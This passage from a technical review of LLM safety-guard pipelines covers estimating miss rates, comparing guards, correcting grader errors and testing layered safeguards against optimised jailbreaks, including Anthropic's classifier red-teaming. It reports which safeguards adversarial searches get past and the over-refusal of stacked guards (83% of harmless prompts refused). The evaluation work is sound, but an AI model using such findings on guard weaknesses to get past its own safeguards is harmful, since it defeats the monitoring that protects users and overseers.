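Measuring the rate precisely takes far more tests. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules, and says that keeping the error to 20% or less takes roughly 100 confirmed violations. If one video in 100,000 breaks the rules, finding that many means reviewing about ten million videos. For violations that people see very rarely, Meta estimates only an upper limit.

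Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on requests that a guard scored just below its threshold. This makes harm look more common than it is, so each harmful request has to count for the number of requests it represents. Its weight is 1 divided by its chance of being reviewed. Suppose a pipeline has allowed a million requests and reviewers can read 10,000:

| Guard score | Allowed requests | Reviewed | Harmful found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
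|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Lower | 990,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 198 | 0 |

Without weights, the estimated rate would be 6 in 10,000, or 0.06%, which is fifty times too high. The weighted estimate is 12 in a million. If that is right, a random sample of 10,000 requests would have had only about an 11% chance of including a harmful one.

The weakness is in the second row, where finding nothing in 5,000 reviews gives an upper limit of 0.06%, or about 590 of the 990,000 requests. The estimate of 12 could therefore be far too low if the guard gives some kind of harm a low score. GuardChain's word-frequency classifier gave low scores to most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts it missed.

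Reviewers can make the blind spot permanent if they use past results to decide where to look. Liu explains that if they have never found a violation in some range of scores, the method may stop sampling there, while people who post banned videos learn to make ones that score low. Reviewers can prevent this by choosing part of the sample, perhaps 10% to 50%, without regard to score. Scores from a different kind of guard outside the pipeline might also help them find some of these requests.

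Pinterest has used score-based sampling every day for over a year to measure how often people see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that the method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Every item keeps some chance of selection, including those with no score. In their simulations, a less accurate score widened the interval by up to 63% but introduced almost no bias. When they made selection depend more heavily on the score by raising it to the fourth power, the interval was almost three times as wide as with the plain score.

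Sampling by a poor score can be less efficient than sampling at random. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tried dividing the items into groups before sampling by score within each group. On a small breast-cancer data set, sampling by score alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, while the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient. On a set of handwritten digits, sampling by score alone did better than the combined method.

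### Estimating misses from two guards' overlap

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking them, and checking how many of a second catch already have marks. An operator can do something similar with two guards that check the same traffic. If their errors are independent, guard B misses the same proportion of the requests that A missed as of the requests that A caught. It follows that:

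missed by both = caught only by A × caught only by B / caught by both

Engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects remain after two people inspect a piece of software. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies it to two text classifiers. In a sample of 2,000 prediction markets, one flagged 49, the other flagged 56, and 30 were on both lists. Together they found 75, and the method estimates a total of about 91, with an interval of 78 to 104.

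The paper warns that the estimate is too low if the two classifiers tend to find the same items. Guards often do, and in Yang's data, where the true number of harmful actions is known, the effect is easy to calculate:

| Pair | Caught by both | Caught only by the first | Caught only by the second | Estimated missed by both | Really missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus judge | 433 | 52 | 68 | 8 | 7 |
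| Haiku judge and Opus judge | 471 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 29 |

The estimate is very accurate for the rule layer and a judge, whose misses had almost no correlation. For two judges, the estimate is 2, but 29 actions got past both. When the guards' errors are positively correlated, more items fall in "caught by both" and fewer in the two "only" columns, so the formula divides a smaller product by a larger number and the result is too low. The operator sees two guards that nearly always agree and wrongly concludes that almost nothing got past both. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes the same underestimate in public-health records.

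False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that when one list is complete and correct, the estimated total is too high by a factor of 1 divided by the other list's precision. If a quarter of the other list's entries are false, the estimate is a third too high. Reviewers should therefore confirm that the flagged requests are harmful before anyone counts them. Even then, the estimate is best treated as a minimum unless the guards work in very different ways.

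### Comparing an old guard with a new one

Comparing two guards takes fewer tests if both judge the same items. Kaur calculates that if each version of a guard judges a separate set, each set needs about 3,700 items to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 1% to 0.5%. If both versions judge the same items, and the new one catches half of the old one's misses without adding any, about 1,350 items are enough.

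The usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores every item on which the guards agree. If b is the number of harmful items that only the old guard missed and c the number that only the new guard missed, equally good guards should split these disagreements about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. The exact test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as the real one. With more than about 25 disagreements, a shortcut works well:

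(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the guards were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. When Yang replaced the archived Sonnet judge with Sonnet 5, b was 15 and c was 72, which gives a value of 37, so chance does not plausibly explain the increase in misses.

The gain from pairing can be large. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a safeguard that sends the protected model several slightly altered copies of each prompt, and it cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 65%. Of 300 attempts, 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it, which gives a p-value of 0.0003. If the two sets of 300 had been unrelated, the same success rates would have given a p-value of about 0.01. Both p-values are somewhat too low, because the attempts covered 100 harmful requests three times each and so were not fully independent.

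The exact two-sided test cannot reach the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, even if they all favour the same guard. A p-value above 0.05 is not evidence that the guards are equally good. If the new guard misses four items that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed, the p-value is 0.38, but the new guard may well be worse. The operator should run the test separately on harmful and harmless items.

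### When the grader makes mistakes

People or language models have to decide which items are harmful, and they make errors of their own. Let r be the share of harmful items that the grader labels harmful, and f the share of harmless items that it wrongly labels harmful. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

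true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

When harm is rare, f matters much more than r, just as a guard's false alarms can outnumber its correct blocks. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their grading instructions mainly to reduce false flags.

Suppose a grader labels 30 of 10,000 allowed requests harmful, with r at 90% and f at 0.2%. The corrected rate is 0.11%, or about 11 harmful requests instead of 30. But if the operator measured f by finding 2 errors in 1,000 harmless items, the exact interval for f runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. At the lower end the corrected rate is 0.31%, and at the upper end it is below zero, which is impossible. With only 30 flags, having a person check them all would be simpler, though this would not reveal harm the grader missed.

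*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in both r and f. It also recommends giving more of the human labels to whichever group, harmful or harmless items, adds more uncertainty. When harm is rare, that means using most of the labels on harmless items.

The correction works badly with a weak grader because it divides by r − f, and when the two are close, small errors become large ones. It can also mislead when comparing models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions and was much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Applying the same correction to both reversed the result, so the better model appeared worse with high confidence. An operator comparing two pipelines should therefore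 measure the grader's errors separately on each pipeline's answers.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the grader misses some harmful answers. If it recognises only 70% of them, supporting a failure rate "below 0.1%" takes about 4,280 clean tests instead of 2,995.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 6,474 grading calls, the grader changed its harmful-or-not label in 4.7% of them and its more detailed score in 17.6%, even on its most repeatable setting. So they graded each answer five times and used the majority label.

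The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader from another developer judged 167 of these (70%) to be successful attacks. A model trained to avoid harmful content may refuse to grade an answer because it is harmful, so counting refusals as "no harm" hides the worst cases. In the main attack, counting them this way would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

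The second grader agreed with the first on 78% to 87% of the answers the first had labeled, across three runs. Much of that agreement could be chance, since two graders who both give the same label most of the time will often match. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.59.

One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated verdicts. The researcher agreed with the grader on 79% of sampled answers that had received the same label all five times, but on only 56% of those whose labels had differed, which is no better than chance. Overall, the researcher found 494 successful attacks and the automated graders found 402.

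Most of the 618 answers were ones the grader had found difficult, so these figures do not describe its general accuracy. On this sample r was 69% and f was 48%, and a correction based on them would magnify any error in the measured rate almost fivefold. An operator should estimate r and f on a random sample of the answers to be graded. The human labels are also uncertain, because they came from one person, who gave the same label 93% of the time when judging 124 of the answers again.

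Replacing the automated labels with the researcher's, where available, raised success rates by up to 6 points. Grading errors of that size are far too small to explain the best safeguard's reduction of the success rate from 74% to 3%, but they cast doubt on small differences between the other safeguards.

### Adversaries who adapt

These intervals estimate the miss rate only for requests drawn in the same way as the test items. They don't apply to an adversary who adapts, because such an adversary searches for requests that the guards miss and can reuse any that work.

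Testers can imitate such an adversary, but if an expert tries 100 requests and bases each one on the result of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one test. Supporting the claim that fewer than 1% of such campaigns succeed would take 299 independent campaigns, each starting afresh and all unsuccessful.

A few campaigns can still be informative if they reliably separate weak pipelines from strong ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of weak pipelines and 10% of strong ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the pipeline is weak to one-ninth of their previous value. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of strong pipelines, one failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds. To learn how often a campaign succeeds against weak pipelines, testers have to run it against a system they know is weak. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such systems but almost never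 report how often their campaigns succeed against them.

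## Do tests of the parts predict how the whole pipeline behaves?

Separate tests can show which guards are worth having, but they are a poor guide to how the assembled pipeline will behave. Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised harmful requests against six of their seven safeguards running together, and 57% got through, compared with the 47% implied by separate tests of the six. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% implied by separate tests.

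The result on harmless requests is better evidence that the parts affect one another, because much of the gap on harmful requests may come from how the 47% was calculated.

### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who wants to know whether two guards fail together could be asking any of these:

- Can a harmful request get past each guard when it faces them one at a time?
- Do both guards allow the same input?
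- Does anything harmful get through when both guards are running?

Suppose a harmful request can take five wordings, and the pipeline uses an any-block rule.

| Wording | Guard A | Guard B | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| 2 | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| 3 | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| 4 | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| 5 | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Wording 1 gets the request past guard A, and wording 3 gets it past guard B, but only wording 5 gets it past both. Without wording 5, the request could still get past each guard separately, but not past the whole pipeline. With wording 5, a person who tries all five wordings is certain to get through, even though both guards fail together on only one of them.

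The earlier formula for joint miss rates applies to the second question because it assumes that both guards read the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three.

### Seven safeguards and 100 harmful requests

Five of the seven safeguards are the guard classifier, likelihood filter, token-anomaly statistic and two probes compared earlier. The other two change how the protected model produces its answer. A refusal-priming prompt adds instructions that make the model more likely to refuse. A perturbation aggregator gives the model several slightly altered copies of the request, checks whether most of the responses are refusals, and returns a response from the majority.

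The main tests used Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model with fairly weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised the wording of the 100 harmful requests to get past each safeguard, then did the same for the model with no safeguard. They ran every search three times with independent random starts. An attempt succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer, and 74% of attempts succeeded with no safeguard. To measure needless refusals, they used 100 harmless prompts that matched the harmful ones in subject.

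### Two runs with no guard agree just as well

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard alone and compared which requests succeeded against each one. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. From these figures alone, the safeguards appear to share weaknesses.

Two runs against the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620, based on three estimates ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so the same ones tend to succeed each time. The highest correlation between two safeguards was only 0.026 above this average. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that of two runs with no safeguard.

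The experiment gives no reason to blame any particular pairing of safeguards, but it doesn't show that they fail independently, which would give a correlation near zero. Differences in request difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

The pairs that included the guard classifier had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110. The classifier stopped nearly everything, so too little got past it to learn much about whether it shares weaknesses with the others.

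### Most of the safeguards changed almost nothing

For the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all 800 inputs from one full set of searches through every safeguard and also through the unguarded model.

| Safeguard | Inputs blocked, of 800 | Model's usual answer returned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 800 | 73.5% |
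| Token-anomaly statistic | 7 | 793 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 770 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 3 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0 | 57.0% |
| Guard classifier | 786 | 14 | 1.4% |

Four of the seven safeguards left almost every input unaffected. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe did nothing on these inputs, so each had a correlation of exactly 1 with the other and with no safeguard at all. The correlation between the two could be mistaken for a perfectly shared weakness.

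It also hardly mattered which safeguard an input had been optimised against, because a search cannot adapt to a safeguard that does nothing. With the classifier excluded, inputs succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were optimised against and 69.5% of the time against the others.

The strict 1% thresholds may be part of the cause. Looser thresholds might have made some of these guards useful, but with more false alarms. These results also come from only one of the three runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

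### What got through the assembled pipeline

Alotaibi and Ahmed optimised inputs to get past several safeguards running together. They compared the result with an estimate from the separate tests, which counted a request as getting through only if it had got past each safeguard on its own.

| Safeguards running together | Measured success | Estimate from separate tests | Best single safeguard in the group |
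|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard classifier | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

The guard classifier provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six guardrails lowered the attack success rate from 3% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the classifier, the six together did somewhat better than the best single one, but none of the four pairs did better than the stronger guardrail in the pair alone.

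In all five groups without the classifier, the separate tests made the pipeline look safer than it was. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards. The differences are statistically significant, but there is a simpler explanation for much of them. The searches are random, so a request that fails against a safeguard once may succeed on another try, but the estimate counts that one failure as permanent protection.

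Their own baseline shows how large this effect can be. If 74% of attempts succeed with no safeguard and the correlation between runs is 0.620, two runs will both succeed on about 67% of requests:

0.74² + 0.620 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

So under this method, two imaginary safeguards that do nothing would appear to cut the success rate from 74% to 67%. The estimates for three of the four real pairs were 65% to 67%. A calculation from the study's figures on how much the requests vary in difficulty gives a success rate of about 50% for six imaginary safeguards, close to the 47% estimated for the six real ones.

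The estimate can also be wrong in the other direction, as the example with five wordings showed. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, reported such a case. The separate tests implied that 19% of requests would get past all six safeguards, but the search against all six found no input that did. The later version used different thresholds, independent random starts and three runs instead of one. It is unclear which of these changes reversed the result, but a single run of an assembled pipeline is evidently not enough.

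### Refusals that no part shows alone

Luck in searching cannot explain the gap between 60% and 83%, because harmless prompts involve no search. The result was also the same in all three runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a harmless prompt as refused if it got no answer, whether a guard blocked it or the model declined.

| Set-up | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% |
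| Token-anomaly statistic | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% |
| Guard classifier | 26% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% |
| All seven, estimated from separate tests | 60% |
| All seven, measured together | 83% |

The 60% is the share of prompts that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. If every safeguard only read the original prompt and gave a verdict, the assembled pipeline would refuse exactly those prompts. The pipeline actually refused all of them and 23 others that no safeguard had refused alone.

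Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that change how the model generates its answer. Suppose the model refuses when its caution reaches 8. A harmless question about locks raises caution to 4, the refusal-priming prompt adds 3, and altering the wording adds 2. The model answers with either safeguard alone, at 7 or 6, but refuses with both, at 9, so testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this refusal.

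This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing only those two safeguards. When they removed the guard classifier, the refusal rate fell only from 83% to 82%. The classifier alone allowed 3% of attacks and refused 26% of harmless prompts, while the full pipeline allowed 2% and refused 83%. On these figures, the classifier alone is the better choice for an operator.

Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because these harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate was even higher on a second collection designed to provoke needless refusals, where the pipeline refused 398 of 400 prompts, compared with an estimate of 90%.

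### Newer models and other pipelines

The exact numbers are unlikely to apply to a modern service. Vicuna 7B is old and easy to manipulate, four of the seven safeguards did almost nothing, and the tests used single messages and one fixed order of safeguards. Even the guard classifier's strong result depended on the search method used to optimise the inputs. With the first method, 3% of attempts got past it. With a second, 19% did, although that method tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. The 2% for the full pipeline comes from the first method, so it may also be too low.

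On the more cautious Llama 2 7B Chat, only 15% of attempts succeeded with no safeguard, and none of 300 succeeded against all seven. Without the classifier, 6.3% succeeded. The estimate was again too low, at 1.3%, and the best single safeguard let through 5.3%. The harmless prompts couldn't be used to measure the effect of combining safeguards, because Llama 2 refused half of them with no safeguard and the full pipeline refused them all.

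The Llama 2 results also show why the unguarded baseline has to be tested on the same inputs as the guarded model. In separate searches, 50% of attempts succeeded against the perturbation aggregator and 15% against the unguarded model. The safeguard seemed to make the model much easier to attack because the search against the aggregator had found stronger inputs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave those inputs to both, 53% succeeded with the aggregator and 42% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

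Evidence from a newer model supports the doubts about stacking guards. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven guards with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, on inputs that no adversary had optimised. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions that differed only in how plainly they stated the aim. The model refused 344 of the requests in the bluntest version but answered them in a softer one.

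With each guard set to a 1% false-alarm rate, the best one missed 153 of the 344. The best pair missed 108, but its combined false-alarm rate was 1.8%. The best single guard missed only 116 when Karne loosened its threshold to allow the same rate. When Karne held the combined rate at 1%, no pair with an any-block rule beat the best single guard. All seven together missed 184, because each needed a stricter threshold to stay within the shared limit.

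Separate tests can predict the whole pipeline's behavior fairly well when one guard does all the blocking. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes a four-layer pipeline that stopped 96.0% of harmful samples and wrongly blocked 16.0% of harmless ones. On a larger set, its judge alone stopped 95.4% and wrongly blocked 12.3%. The close match is to be expected, because every block in the pipeline test came from the judge. That test had only 50 harmless samples, so the share of harmless samples the pipeline wrongly blocks could really be anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

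The extra tokens that defences use can also add up. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences for an agent's memory on ordinary conversations. The two that call a language model increased token use by 1.5% and 3.0%, and all four together increased it by 4.5%. The combination caused no detectable loss of accuracy. But the defences rarely acted, and two never did, so they had few chances to interfere with each other. A pipeline that often blocks or rewrites text could behave differently.

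### When "send to a human" counts as a catch

A pipeline's measured miss rate also depends on how the tester scores an escalation. In Yang's study of agent actions, guards could answer "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other four guards each gave it on 2 to 17. Yang scored every result twice, first counting "review" as a catch and then as a miss, and lists five conclusions that changed.

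| Conclusion about GPT-5.5 | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra actions it caught when added to three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
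| Independent guards that a pair including it is worth | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang calls all five reversals, though some are closer to changes of degree. The third covers all the pairs of judges, and its result was only partial when GPT-5.5's escalations ("review" verdicts) counted as catches. Counting them this way made GPT-5.5 look better in every case.

Neither way of scoring is right for every pipeline, because what happens next depends on the reviewer. If reviewers stop a share h of the harmful actions they receive, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate is:

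(8 + 47 × (1 − h)) / 560

With reviewers who stop 90%, the miss rate is 2.3%. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, GPT-5.5's miss rate would be 8.7%, almost as high as with no review. Trained reviewers who see only a few escalated cases would probably do better, but Yang had no human reviewers to measure. An operator should report both scores until h has been measured.

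### Leaving out one guard at a time

A leave-one-out test switches off one guard, runs the pipeline again and compares the results. It is a good way to find a guard that adds no protection, but it can be misleading when guards overlap. Suppose two guards catch the same 90 of 100 harmful requests. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless, but removing both lets all 100 through.

The result therefore describes what a guard adds to the others still running, as *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) points out about its own test. In that system, which protects memory shared between agents, removing the check on what enters shared memory lowered the defence score from 73.6% to 60.0%. Removing any other single check lowered it less. An operator who wants to remove two guards should test the pipeline without both, instead of relying on the results of removing each one separately.

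A guard can also appear useless because nothing reached it. In *MutMem* (2026), another study of agent memory, an early layer removed all the planted text from what the agent retrieved. This left nothing for a later layer to withhold, so the experiment gave no estimate of that layer's value.

In a cascade, it can be unclear what switching off a stage means. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*. On a test of 25,000 prompts, the gateway's early stages sent 7,453 borderline cases to a neural classifier. They switched this classifier off in three ways, and also tested keeping it in place but replacing its answers with a fixed verdict.

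| Change to the classifier | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Off, with its cases released to later checks | 674 |
| Off, with its cases left unresolved | 135 |
| Off, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Always answers "malicious" | 12 |
| Always answers "benign" | 140 |

The two fixed verdicts show that the classifier's answers could affect at most 152 decisions. Most of the 674-decision effect came from releasing the cases, because the gateway normally blocks anything unresolved. A typical report would give only the 674 figure and credit all of it to the classifier.

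All 152 cases were attacks, so no classifier in that position could have done better than a rule that always answered "malicious". Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one made little difference. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend testing fixed verdicts alongside any test that removes a stage. Of the 19 layered defences they reviewed, 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts, but only one came with a full explanation of what happened to the cases the missing part would have handled.

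### A checklist for the whole pipeline

1. **Run the model with no guards.** Use the same harmful and harmless inputs as in the full test, and include harmful requests that the model sometimes answers. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), which tested guards around agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra, one benchmark had a 0.1% attack success rate with no guard, so no guard could show a benefit there. Another had a rate of 44.6%, which guards around the individual agents cut to 15.0%. Karne's results suggest reporting recall separately for requests the model answers. On the softest wordings, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests the model refused but only 4% of those it answered.

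2. **Run the assembled pipeline as users will meet it.** Keep the real order, thresholds and time limits, and count the model's own refusals as well as the guards' blocks. Check the logs to confirm that every guard gave a verdict on every item it should have seen. When Bhowmik first combined the four memory defences, one lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. It crashed, so the fault was obvious, but a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

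3. **Leave out each guard in turn.** Record how many items reached it in the full pipeline and what happened to those items without it. For a guard in a cascade, add one run in which it always allows and one in which it always blocks. Repeat the test on harmless inputs, because removing a guard may reduce false alarms more than it increases misses.

4. **Look for paths around the guards.** Send a test item that should always be blocked through every route to the model, the user or a tool, including retries, uploaded files, stored answers and any backup model. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, makes the guard a compulsory part of the path to the motors. If the guard crashes, the controller cannot simply carry out the model's original command.

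5. **Make each guard fail on purpose.** Test a slow reply, an unreadable verdict and a lost connection separately, since different code may handle each one. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a guard against leaks of sensitive data by coding agents, blocks the prompt in all three cases and waits ten seconds by default before treating a reply as late. Then switch off all the guards that share a server or supplier at once. Blocking everything is not always safe for a machine that is already moving, so *AuthGuard-R* allows a few emergency actions to be approved in advance, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous grip.

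## What has been measured on pipelines in use, and by whom?

Companies that run guards on live services can measure how many requests the guards escalate or block and what they cost. They can't count the harmful requests that get through unnoticed, so evidence about misses comes mainly from people they invite to look for weaknesses. In Anthropic's tests, the most detailed published so far, these people found too few serious weaknesses to show that the newest pipeline is stronger than the oldest.

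Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers pipeline guards its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to a constitution, a written set of rules that the company uses to generate training examples.

### Four versions of Anthropic's pipeline

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. The first, their rebuild of a January 2025 design, used one classifier for requests and another that read only responses. The second replaced both with a single exchange classifier. The third was a cascade in which a small language model screened everything and escalated about 10% of traffic to a classifier roughly three times its size. In the fourth, a probe did the screening instead, and when it escalated an exchange, the pipeline averaged the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

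| Version | Protected model | Computation relative to the first version | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe-classifier average | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The small model was the obvious part of the cascade to replace because it used about 77% of the pipeline's computation. It used a third as much computation per exchange as the larger classifier but processed ten times as many exchanges. A probe does the same screening with almost no computation.

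The fourth version needed about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from rearranging the guards. It also used a newer, better-optimised classifier that needs a third of the computation, which would be 50% on the table's scale if it ran on all traffic. The fourth version runs it on only 5.5% of traffic, which would bring the figure down to about 2.75%, close to the reported 3.5%. The probe's screening therefore accounts for roughly a fourteenfold saving, and the newer classifier for the other factor of three.

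The percentages refer to the cost of the guards, not of running Claude. The original design added 23% to the cost of running the protected model. If the rebuilt version added about as much, the fourth version would add 0.8%.

### A month of live traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the fourth version in shadow mode on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole pipeline flagged 0.05%. If the probe blocked everything it escalates, it would refuse about 110 times as many requests as the pipeline flagged.

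The probe reduced computation less in live use than in the laboratory. On stored test data, a probe backed by the same larger classifier had used about 100 times less computation than the classifier alone. In live use, 5.5% of traffic was escalated to the classifier, so the reduction can't be more than about eighteenfold. Either the company chose a more cautious threshold for live use, or ordinary traffic set off the probe more often than the test data did.

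Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original design, a nearly eightfold drop. Most of that drop came before any of the new ideas, because their own rebuild of the original design refused only 0.073% of requests. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused fewer requests than the final version, with the cascade refusing 360 in a million compared with the final version's 500.

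Some of that difference may come from the probe, which flagged more harmless scientific requests in offline tests than the external classifiers did. Some may also come from the traffic, because the versions guarded different models at different times. The paper describes its refusal rates as first-week figures in one place and as results of the month-long shadow run in another. The final version uses much less compute than the cascade, but these figures don't show that it refuses fewer harmless requests.

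The 0.05% also includes both correct flags and false alarms. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, but it could be well below. A shadow run doesn't measure misses unless someone also reads a sample of the requests the pipeline would have allowed.

### Why adding the probe helped

Cunningham and colleagues tried several combinations of guards on about 7,000 exchanges in which paid testers had tried to get weapons-related information. None of the testers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The researchers set every combination to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, so differences in false alarms could not explain the results. The average of the probe and the larger external classifier let through less of the harmful material than either did alone. It also beat the average of the two external classifiers,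 which takes more compute to run.

The likely reason is that the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. The researchers measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two guards rank the items in the same order. The two external classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger classifier's.

A small calculation shows why this matters. If two guards' scores have errors of equal variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of:

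σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, it removes 25%. (These two correlations are invented for illustration.)

The average of the two guards let through less than either guard alone. This is better evidence that the probe is useful than low correlation, which would not be enough by itself. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for the test, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

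The probe learned from about a quarter of the exchanges used to train the external classifiers, so the difference in their mistakes probably comes from the probe reading the protected model's activations instead of the text. This fits Yang's study, where adding a guard that worked differently helped more than adding another language model.

In the live pipeline, the final score for an escalated exchange is:

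final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. If the probe puts the probability of harm at 90% and the classifier puts it at 30%, the combined probability is about 70%. If the classifier puts it at 1% instead, the combined probability is about 30%. The classifier can reverse the probe's result, but only when the probability it gives is very close to 0% or 100%. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, the judge's verdict replaces the probe's.

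### Is the newest version harder to get past?

Anthropic paid outside testers up to $35,000 to get past the guards. It counted a serious failure when a single approach produced answers to at least six of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Language models graded the answers against checklists. The table adds exact 95% Poisson intervals, which treat the failures as rare, independent events.

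| Version | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe, then probe-classifier average | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The newest version had the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four. But its interval overlaps most of the first version's. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is better. The first and last versions had 14 failures between them. If both versions were equally hard to get past, the last would have had one failure or none about 15% of the time, because testers made fewer attempts on it.

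Even zero failures in 198,000 attempts would have left some doubt, because the upper limit on the failure rate would still have been 1.9 per 100,000, the rate measured for the first version.

All three later versions read the response together with the request, and the evidence that this helps is somewhat better. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the first version, the chance of a result at least this good would be about 4.5%. This is suggestive, but it comes from pooling three different systems after the results were known.

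The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest, because one skilled tester's many attempts are not independent. The testing conditions also changed between versions:

- The protected models were different, and a newer model may refuse more by itself. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.
- For the last two versions, Anthropic gave testers practice questions and grading checklists, which should have made serious failures easier to find.
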